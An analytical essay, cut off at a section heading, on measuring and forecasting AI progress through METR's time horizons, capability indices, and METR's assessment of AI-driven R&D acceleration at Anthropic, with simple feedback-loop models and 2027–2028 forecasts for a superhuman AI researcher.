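Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, now the most widely cited measure of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization calculates it:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which stops one very slow person from distorting the result.
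2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, $p$, to the time $t$ that people needed:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other constant, $\beta$, determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, $h$ was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was about one hour, so $\beta$ was about 0.56.

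A time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The people METR times are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

At an AI's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies widely from task to task rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that in 83% of the pairings of an AI with a task, every attempt had the same outcome, so running an agent again after it fails often won't help.

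### From seven months to about four

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | not known |

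All but the last two rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last row is second-hand, from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites a report in The Information that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably with a 50% success rate. The figure is plausible, since growth from 12 to 40 hours in seven months means doubling every four months.

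In March 2025 METR found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, gives almost exactly the same doubling time for the whole period. But it gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for models released since 2024. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months as of November 2026.

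Part of the change comes from the new tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. But even on the old tasks, the doubling time for models released since 2024 is 109 days, so most of the speed-up is real.

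Reasoning models probably explain the acceleration in AI ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight possible growth curves to early data on four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, including METR's, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for models that reason before answering and one for those that don't. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that did show it concentrate on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

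### Where the trend leads by the end of 2029

Astra was released forty months before the end of the decade. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{40/d}$ in that time. The table starts from horizons of 40 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80%. Benjamin Todd gives the three-hour figure for the best models in September 2026. The table counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

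| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2029, 50% success | Horizon at the end of 2029, 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (the trend since 2024) | 206 years | 15 years |
| 3.6 months (the November 2026 figure) | 44 years | 3.3 years |
| 4 months | 20 years | 1.5 years |
| 7 months (the trend since 2019) | 1 year | 4 weeks |

At any of the three faster rates, AI would by then succeed 80% of the time on software projects that take a skilled person more than a year. At the old rate, it would succeed on year-long projects only 50% of the time. If the doubling time is four months, AI reaches 80% success at any given task length about 15 months after it reaches 50%.

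Most employers would want a success rate above 80%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more short tasks, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. The fitted curve would give Astra a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but that figure mostly reflects how unreliable the curve is at the extremes.

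The table also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical re-analysis on LessWrong, fitted four shapes to the results: steady exponential growth, two curves that accelerate and one that levels off. All four fit about equally well. With steady growth, the 50% horizon reaches a month in September 2028 and 125 years in July 2032. With the simplest accelerating curve, it reaches them in November 2027 and December 2029. With the curve that levels off, AI almost never gets to month-long tasks. A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019, and that over the whole period only steady or slightly accelerating growth would probably fit well. The re-analysis then added the older models, and all four still fit about equally well. Choosing between them therefore depends on one's beliefs about AI research, which people had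 hoped to base on the trend.

Even a correct extrapolation would be hard to interpret. According to METR's January note on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026), an AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. None of the tasks involves working with other people, though most three-year projects do, so the results can't show which.

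### Why ability has become harder to measure

In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. These capabilities also "are getting harder to measure", as the full title adds, mainly because the tests have become too easy for the best models. None of the 228 earlier tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

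Longer tasks are expensive to create and hard to time. Of the 31 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* that should take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. In a March note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) found that four-fifths of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time, so a task labelled as 16 hours could take anywhere from four to 64.

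A handful of tasks can also change a model's score substantially. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. Nearly all of the drop came from a few problems about optimizing code, which the model is very good at.

The choice of statistical method matters even more at 80% success. For what was probably Opus 4.5, METR's standard method gives an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. The LessWrong re-analysis gives about five minutes, because it accounts for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. But a statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got results about twice METR's. The two models treat tasks with estimated times differently, which may explain much of the gap.

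The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and included failed attempts, which METR ignores. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too high or too low. At a doubling time of four months, an error of that size shifts the date at which AI reaches a given task length by only about five months. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

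Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, that equal proportional increases in task length are not equal increases in difficulty. For AI, tasks that take people two minutes are about as hard as tasks that take thirty. Going from three minutes to half an hour was therefore much easier than going from half an hour to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 hours. AI could stall for years at a point where tasks suddenly get harder, or advance quickly through another range where length hardly affects difficulty.

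### The capabilities index and mathematics

An index that combines many tests is less affected by the peculiarities of any one set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) puts models on a single scale by estimating the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, much as exam boards compare students who sat different papers. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1.

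The best score therefore rose by 20 points in the 14 months before GPT-5 and by 16 in the 13 months after it. On this index, progress across the industry did not speed up over the past year, although Cotra reports that the rate of progress has roughly doubled on Anthropic's internal version. As another test of acceleration, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos would have an 80% time horizon of about six hours, which would have been well ahead of the trend. He later put the figure for the best models at three hours, about what steady doubling every four months would have produced.

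Neither comparison is conclusive, because nobody knows whether a one-point gain reflects the same increase in ability at 160 as at 140. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, correctly argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as degrees of temperature do, so claims that progress is exponential or has hit a wall describe the measure and may not describe the ability. This matters less for questions that need no scale, such as whether AI can do a particular job.

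AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check. When it appeared in November 2024, the best models solved under 2%. Thirteen months later, GPT-5.2 solved about 40% of the problems outside the hardest tier. Epoch AI has since added a set of problems that mathematicians had not solved. In September 2026, Lee reported that Astra had scored a record 170 on the mathematical part of the index, though it trailed Fable 5.1 on software by 164 to 167.

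AI then solved or helped solve problems far harder than those in any benchmark. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can also happen without an outside force. Computers can check both proofs. That month, mathematicians using AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers that was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

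METR's method can't place these results on its scale because the scale is based on how long a person took to succeed, and nobody had succeeded. The results show that AI can surpass the best human experts in at least one demanding field, which is strong evidence against the idea that systems trained on human work can only imitate it. They are weaker evidence about fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

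### Judgement, office work and robots

METR's November update includes some tasks that a program can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged that none of the tests would be useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

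The test-design result matters most for forecasts, because the short timelines depend on AI learning to design good experiments. But it comes from only one task. A few people at one organization graded the work, and they may have high standards.

Epoch AI has run the most relevant recent test of office work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The models had to find the relevant background and choose the right tools themselves. The top two models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In November, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores at the time, and none met the standard for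 an employee.

Work that scores 65% is less useful than the score suggests, because somebody has to find and fix the missing third. The score does suggest that AI is close to being able to do this kind of work. When Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried earlier to hand over his own job to AI, it failed every task, and he forecast that it would no longer do so by the end of the decade. The tasks and marking have changed since then, so the two results don't show a trend.

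Paid freelance work gives a more varied sample. The *Remote Labor Index*, published in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tested AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. The models in Epoch AI's November test are all newer and probably do better, but at the time there was a large gap between this result and AI's performance on software, where it could already do tasks lasting several hours.

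Hong and colleagues give reasons why benchmarks make AI look more useful than it is. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones rather than to compare AI with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to mark. Companies sometimes train their models for particular tests. METR found that its own agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have led with its results on more realistic tasks, and that far fewer people would then have noticed the findings.

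AI's lag on such work varies by field. METR reported in a January note that time horizons for operating a computer visually, clicking through windows as an office worker does, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If both double every four months, computer use is about two years behind. In most of the fields METR has examined, horizons have grown at similar rates from very different starting points. But for some kinds of work, time horizons are a poor measure of AI ability. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues of a wide range of economically useful tasks, in which the time people needed was a weak predictor of whether AI would succeed.

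Robots are further behind. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which AI systems control a simulated robot doing 50 household chores, the winner earned 26% of the available credit, even though it didn't have to deal with real motors and sensors. That result is a year old, and robots have probably improved since, but nothing comparable to the advances in mathematics has appeared.

Learning over months is the least tested ability. Epoch AI's jobs and METR's tasks are separate assignments, so a model can forget everything between them without lowering its score. Even a perfect score would not show whether AI can improve at a job by doing it.

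### What the gap means for each definition of AGI

AGI has to do almost all cognitive work, so AI's weakest areas determine when it arrives. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't plan a research project to an employer's satisfaction is not AGI. Further progress in mathematics would bring AGI closer only if the skill carried over to other work. On present trends that could happen before 2030, but the long extrapolated time horizons don't show that it will.

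Definitions based on tests give different answers. On the ten-part test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, a model that was superhuman at mathematics but had no long-term memory would lose only a tenth of the marks for the missing memory. Forecasting sites need criteria that someone can check, and AI improves fastest at tasks with checkable results. A site could therefore declare that AGI had arrived well before most offices could do without people. Under Blaise Agüera y Arcas's looser definition, a model can count as AGI even if it performs poorly at some jobs.

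The gap affects the AI Futures Project's milestones unequally. An automated coder must do the work that METR measures, so the rapid growth in time horizons is good evidence that it could exist before 2030. A superhuman AI researcher also needs research taste, and the failure of every AI-designed test suggests that models had little of it in at least one part of the field. TED-AI would have to handle many remote jobs like the ones at Epoch AI that no model can yet do acceptably. Superintelligence would need to beat the best experts in all of these areas by as much as AI may soon beat them in mathematics.

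## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that AI helps to build better AI. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that most of the acceleration comes from AI. Forecasts of superintelligence within a year or two also depend on each improvement bringing the next one sooner, so that the pace keeps rising even without more chips or people.

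### The software feedback loop

This process is called a software feedback loop, and a simple model shows when it works. Imagine that AI already does all of a company's research and that the company never buys another chip. Let $S$ be the efficiency of its AI algorithms (not research effort, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula). If $S$ doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to $S$. The extra effort speeds up progress by a factor of $S^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is below one if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. But the easy improvements also run out, which slows progress by a factor of $S^{\beta}$. The growth rate of efficiency is then

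$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = g\,S^{\lambda-\beta},$$

where $g$ is the growth rate at the start, when $S = 1$. Solving the equation shows that each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table sets $\lambda$ at 0.75 and supposes that the first doubling takes six months. The values of $\beta$ are invented.

| Doubling of efficiency | $\beta = 0.25$ | $\beta = 0.75$ | $\beta = 1.25$ |
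|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 6 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 6 months | 17 months |
| All of the first ten | 20 months | 5 years | 37 years |

When $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, algorithms become a thousand times more efficient in under two years. Efficiency in the equation becomes infinite shortly afterwards, so some limit outside the model must stop the growth. When $\lambda$ is smaller than $\beta$, progress slows down even though AI still does all the research.

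Past progress gives a rough idea of which case is real. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ must equal the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, both in doublings per year. Benjamin Todd's figure of threefold growth in efficiency is about 1.6 doublings a year. OpenAI's staff grew tenfold in about four years, or 0.8 doublings a year. If research effort depends on staff, the ratio is close to two and the loop accelerates. If it depends instead on computing power for experiments, and that grew fourfold a year, then effort doubled twice a year, so the ratio is 0.8 and the loop slows down. Most researchers think both inputs matter, but they disagree about which matters more.

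A real loop would also have delays, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from a better training method. When Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their forecasting model in August 2026, the forecast probability of a very fast take-off fell.

All three columns of the table start at the same pace. A company could therefore find that AI has doubled its pace of progress and still not know whether the next doubling of efficiency will take more time or less than the last. To find out, it would have to track how the pace changes.

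### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had a team at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

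The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before. It would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

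When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The published data aren't enough to tell which is right. But the best score on Epoch AI's public index rose no faster in the year after GPT-5 than in the year before it, so an estimate of the whole industry's pace should be closer to 1.4 than to 1.9.

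The shape of the rise is also uncertain. Scores from unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and they rule out a single jump when Mythos appeared with no other change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could fit that pattern. A jump may still explain part of the rise. On LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the scores quite well. If the jump came from moving to a larger type of model, it would not repeat every year.

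METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. AI still can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" there. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

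However, companies use computing power to test research ideas as well as to train models. Tadepalli (2026), who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that growth in computing power for these experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. This is plausible because Anthropic's total spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. If Tadepalli is right, AI's share of the acceleration could be well below 80%, and the pace would depend more on Anthropic's budget than on a feedback loop.

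Outsiders can't settle the point because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists the main omissions as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but saw only the public version, says METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration are also missing. The 80% figure is therefore the informed opinion of people who saw the data. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

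The process had other problems. Anthropic cancelled a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticized a company's redactions.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the assessment came out as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic might therefore have wanted investors to think it was speeding up. But in August it had sounded more certain in public than in private that the speed-up was below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version of Anthropic's risk report said AI was not yet speeding up research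 "by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

Anthropic's safety policy treats this factor of two as a warning threshold, which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

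### From a doubled pace to a forecast for 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues used it to estimate that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's own numbers lead there directly. The index rises 1.9 times as fast as before, which is 0.9 more than the old pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra:

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7.$$

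Using 1.4, the figure for all developers, gives only 1.3. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives anything from 1.2 to 2.6.

Hardly anyone had expected a speed-up of 1.7. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who studies AI timelines, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the most aggressive forecast at the AI Futures Project, said in August that the chance of at least 1.7 by November was below 4%. The group then used the new figure to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

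| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's figure | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

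The full model simulates AI research many times, each time with different values for uncertain quantities, such as how fast AI's research taste improves. The group discarded every run in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 did not match METR's figure. In the remaining runs, the median date was February 2027. This is earlier than the straight-line estimates partly because the full model includes the feedback loop, in which automation speeds up further automation. The remaining runs also tend to start with better AI research taste, typically equal to that of the median human researcher in September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because the speed-up then grew more slowly than in most of the runs selected using only the November figure.

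February 2027 is the least reliable date in the table. The model gave the outcome less than a 4% chance. If its settings were wrong, keeping only the runs that match the outcome is sensible. But the model may also leave out something important, or METR's figure may be too high, and discarding runs corrects neither error. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but could not reach strong conclusions. Someone who had good grounds to expect 1.2 and then saw an uncertain measurement of 1.7 should probably choose an estimate between the two.

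The simpler extrapolations are better evidence because they leave out any further speedup from automation, so they don't require $\lambda$ to exceed $\beta$. They do rely on short trends, though. The group also cites a toy model by Tom Davidson that gives superintelligence in around a year, but the model assumes that the loop accelerates, so it isn't evidence of that acceleration.

The forecast's large shift in three months is also a reason for caution. In August, Lifland and colleagues described a simpler method that extends the trend in coding speed. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers once AI made them 20 times as fast. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times a programmer's unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21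 months. This put an automated coder in May 2028, more than a year after the full model's current date for AI replacing the researchers as well. The biggest single reason for the shift was the METR assessment, which covers one company over one year.

Even a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not guarantee superintelligence soon afterwards. Tadepalli points out that people with longer timelines expect the step from one to the other to depend on things outside AI research, such as collecting data on other kinds of work, and that METR's findings are no evidence about that step. The findings should shift the views of someone who doubted that AI could automate AI research, but not of someone who doubted that automated AI research would lead to superhuman doctors and diplomats.

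### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's projects as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But the figure is one of the few public measures of how much Anthropic's engineers get done, and a METR researcher used it in a mid-2026 note to estimate how much faster research itself goes.

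Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments, reading and talking to colleagues. In the simplest economic model, their total output is proportional to the square root of code multiplied by other work. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of

$$\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8.$$

The answer depends little on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If it's a poor substitute, researchers should move their time out of coding, so code can rise eightfold only if AI makes each hour of coding far more productive. When the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, coding has to be about 23 times as fast, and total output still rises 2.7-fold. At 0.25, the value that Demirer and colleagues estimated for programmers on GitHub, coding has to be about 270 times as fast, and researchers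 would spend less than 2% of their time on it. That is hard to believe, so either other work limits research less than it limits software releases, or much of the new code is worth very little.

The code may well be worth less, because AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same function, and easier coding encourages people to build things they would not have bothered with before. If AI's code is one and a half times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains is barely useful, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold and the gain in research output to about 1.6. Other METR staff disagree with the note's conclusion that the gain is probably above two. However, the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

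Faster researchers do not speed up AI progress by the same amount, for two reasons that Cotra sets out. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as from better algorithms, and finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. Suppose that algorithms supplied half of the old pace and that labour and experiments matter equally. If AI makes labour $L$ times as productive and nothing else changes, the overall pace becomes

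$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{L}.$$

| Labour speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Eightfold code, less padding and barely useful work | 1.1 times the old pace |
| 2.8 | Eightfold code, taken at face value | 1.3 |
| 6 | What an overall speed-up of 1.7 would require | 1.7 |
| 9 | What a doubled pace would require | 2 |
| 12 | Informal reports by Anthropic staff | 2.2 |

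Cotra herself estimates that researchers would have to work four to nine times faster to double the pace of AI progress. She raises this to about ten times for the present, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and researchers must keep speeding up to maintain the doubled pace. A tenfold speed-up would give each researcher ten days of working time for every calendar day. This would help more than having ten times as many staff, who would get in each other's way.

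The code figures therefore imply much less acceleration than METR's assessment does. Part of the gap may come from timing, since the code figures stop in June and METR's work ended in October. AI may also have become good at planning and interpreting experiments, which lines of code don't measure. But the gap could also mean that AI deserves less of the credit than METR thinks.

The staff's own figure of 12 can't settle this, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but they have also made the trial hard to repeat. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to join a new trial because they would have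 had to do some tasks without AI. Those who expected to benefit most stayed away, so the new trial's estimates, which Lifland and colleagues give as a speed-up by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, are probably too low.

METR (2026) reported in May that survey respondents estimated AI made them work three times as fast but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. In the same month, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a survey of its own staff in an earlier risk report, citing the survey's small sample and question framing.

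Anthropic's records of how work is divided between people and AI may be a better guide. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* the company's finding that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most spent about $1,000 a day on coding agents at the start of the summer and more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. These figures measure how much work the companies give to AI, which could grow quickly even if the results improved slowly.

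In December 2025 Patel argued that AI still lacked something essential for most jobs, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030. He thinks AI research suits present systems even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians value new concepts, which AI has rarely produced, while AI companies mostly want to know which of many possible changes makes a model better. An AI that persistently tries combinations of known ideas could find many improvements without having a profound idea. This is a strong argument that research taste may matter less than sceptics assume. The comparison with mathematics is weaker when it comes to testing ideas, because checking a proof takes almost no computing power, while testing a training method on a large model can take thousands of chips. More ideas would therefore mean a longer wait for the same computers.

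### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind also uses AI heavily, but in October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to extra computing power and organizational investment.

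AI may be contributing even if the pace is steady. If ideas are getting harder to find, the pace might have fallen without AI's help. But the report shows that a leading company can hand most of its coding to AI without visibly speeding up, as we would expect from the smaller labour speed-ups in the table. It also gives an ordinary explanation for a model that beats the trend, which might account for part of Anthropic's rise. Anthropic may instead have better models for research, or may use them more effectively. The two results are hard to compare directly because each company measured itself with its own index.

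Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's most senior executives, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He meant that AI is helping to build its successors, which can be true even if the pace of progress is constant, though the phrase usually suggests a runaway loop. The October figures may also be out of date, because AI's role in research is growing fast. Until the company publishes newer numbers, its measured index deserves more weight than a remark in an interview.

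### Data that would decide between the readings

Anthropic's next few models will be the quickest test. On METR's trend line, as dprkay reads it, AECI now rises about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the acceleration. If the rise came mostly from a single jump, the index should gain about eight points in the next six months. If the faster pace continues without a feedback loop, it should gain about 15. If the loop has started, it should gain more than 15, at an increasing rate. A superhuman researcher by February would make the answer obvious. The test could still mislead, because models already score near the maximum on many of the index's benchmarks, and because a deliberate delay in training would slow the index's rise for reasons unrelated to AI's ability.

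To know why the pace changed, outsiders would need some of the data that Anthropic redacted. The most useful would be a monthly record of the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability, the number of researchers, and the computing power they use for experiments. With these figures, outsiders could estimate $\lambda$ and $\beta$ and test Tadepalli's explanation. If it is right, efficiency should stop accelerating whenever computing power for experiments levels off.

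A company could measure the labour speed-up directly by giving randomly chosen research teams an older model for a month and comparing how much each group's work improved the next training run. Few companies would want to slow down some of their researchers while competing with rivals, but even a small trial would be more informative than another survey. METR could also repeat its assessment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the same index and statistical choices, which would show whether 1.9 or 1.4 better describes the field.

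None of this would test whether progress in AI research carries over to other work. The best way to test that would be to compare models' scores from before and after AI takes over most of the research, using work that no program can mark, such as the jobs Epoch AI gives to models as if they were its employees. If those scores rose as quickly as the index did, automated AI research would be producing something close to AGI. If they rose more slowly, the companies could have a very fast feedback loop that mostly made AI better at building AI.

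## What could delay it: power, chips, money and deliberate restraint

The trend lines that put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 or 2028 will hold only if computing power keeps growing, investors keep paying for it, and nobody deliberately slows the work by much. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded that growth in chips, energy, data and investment could continue until 2030. It listed shortages of chips or energy, a loss of investor confidence, and tight regulation as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

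### Power and chips

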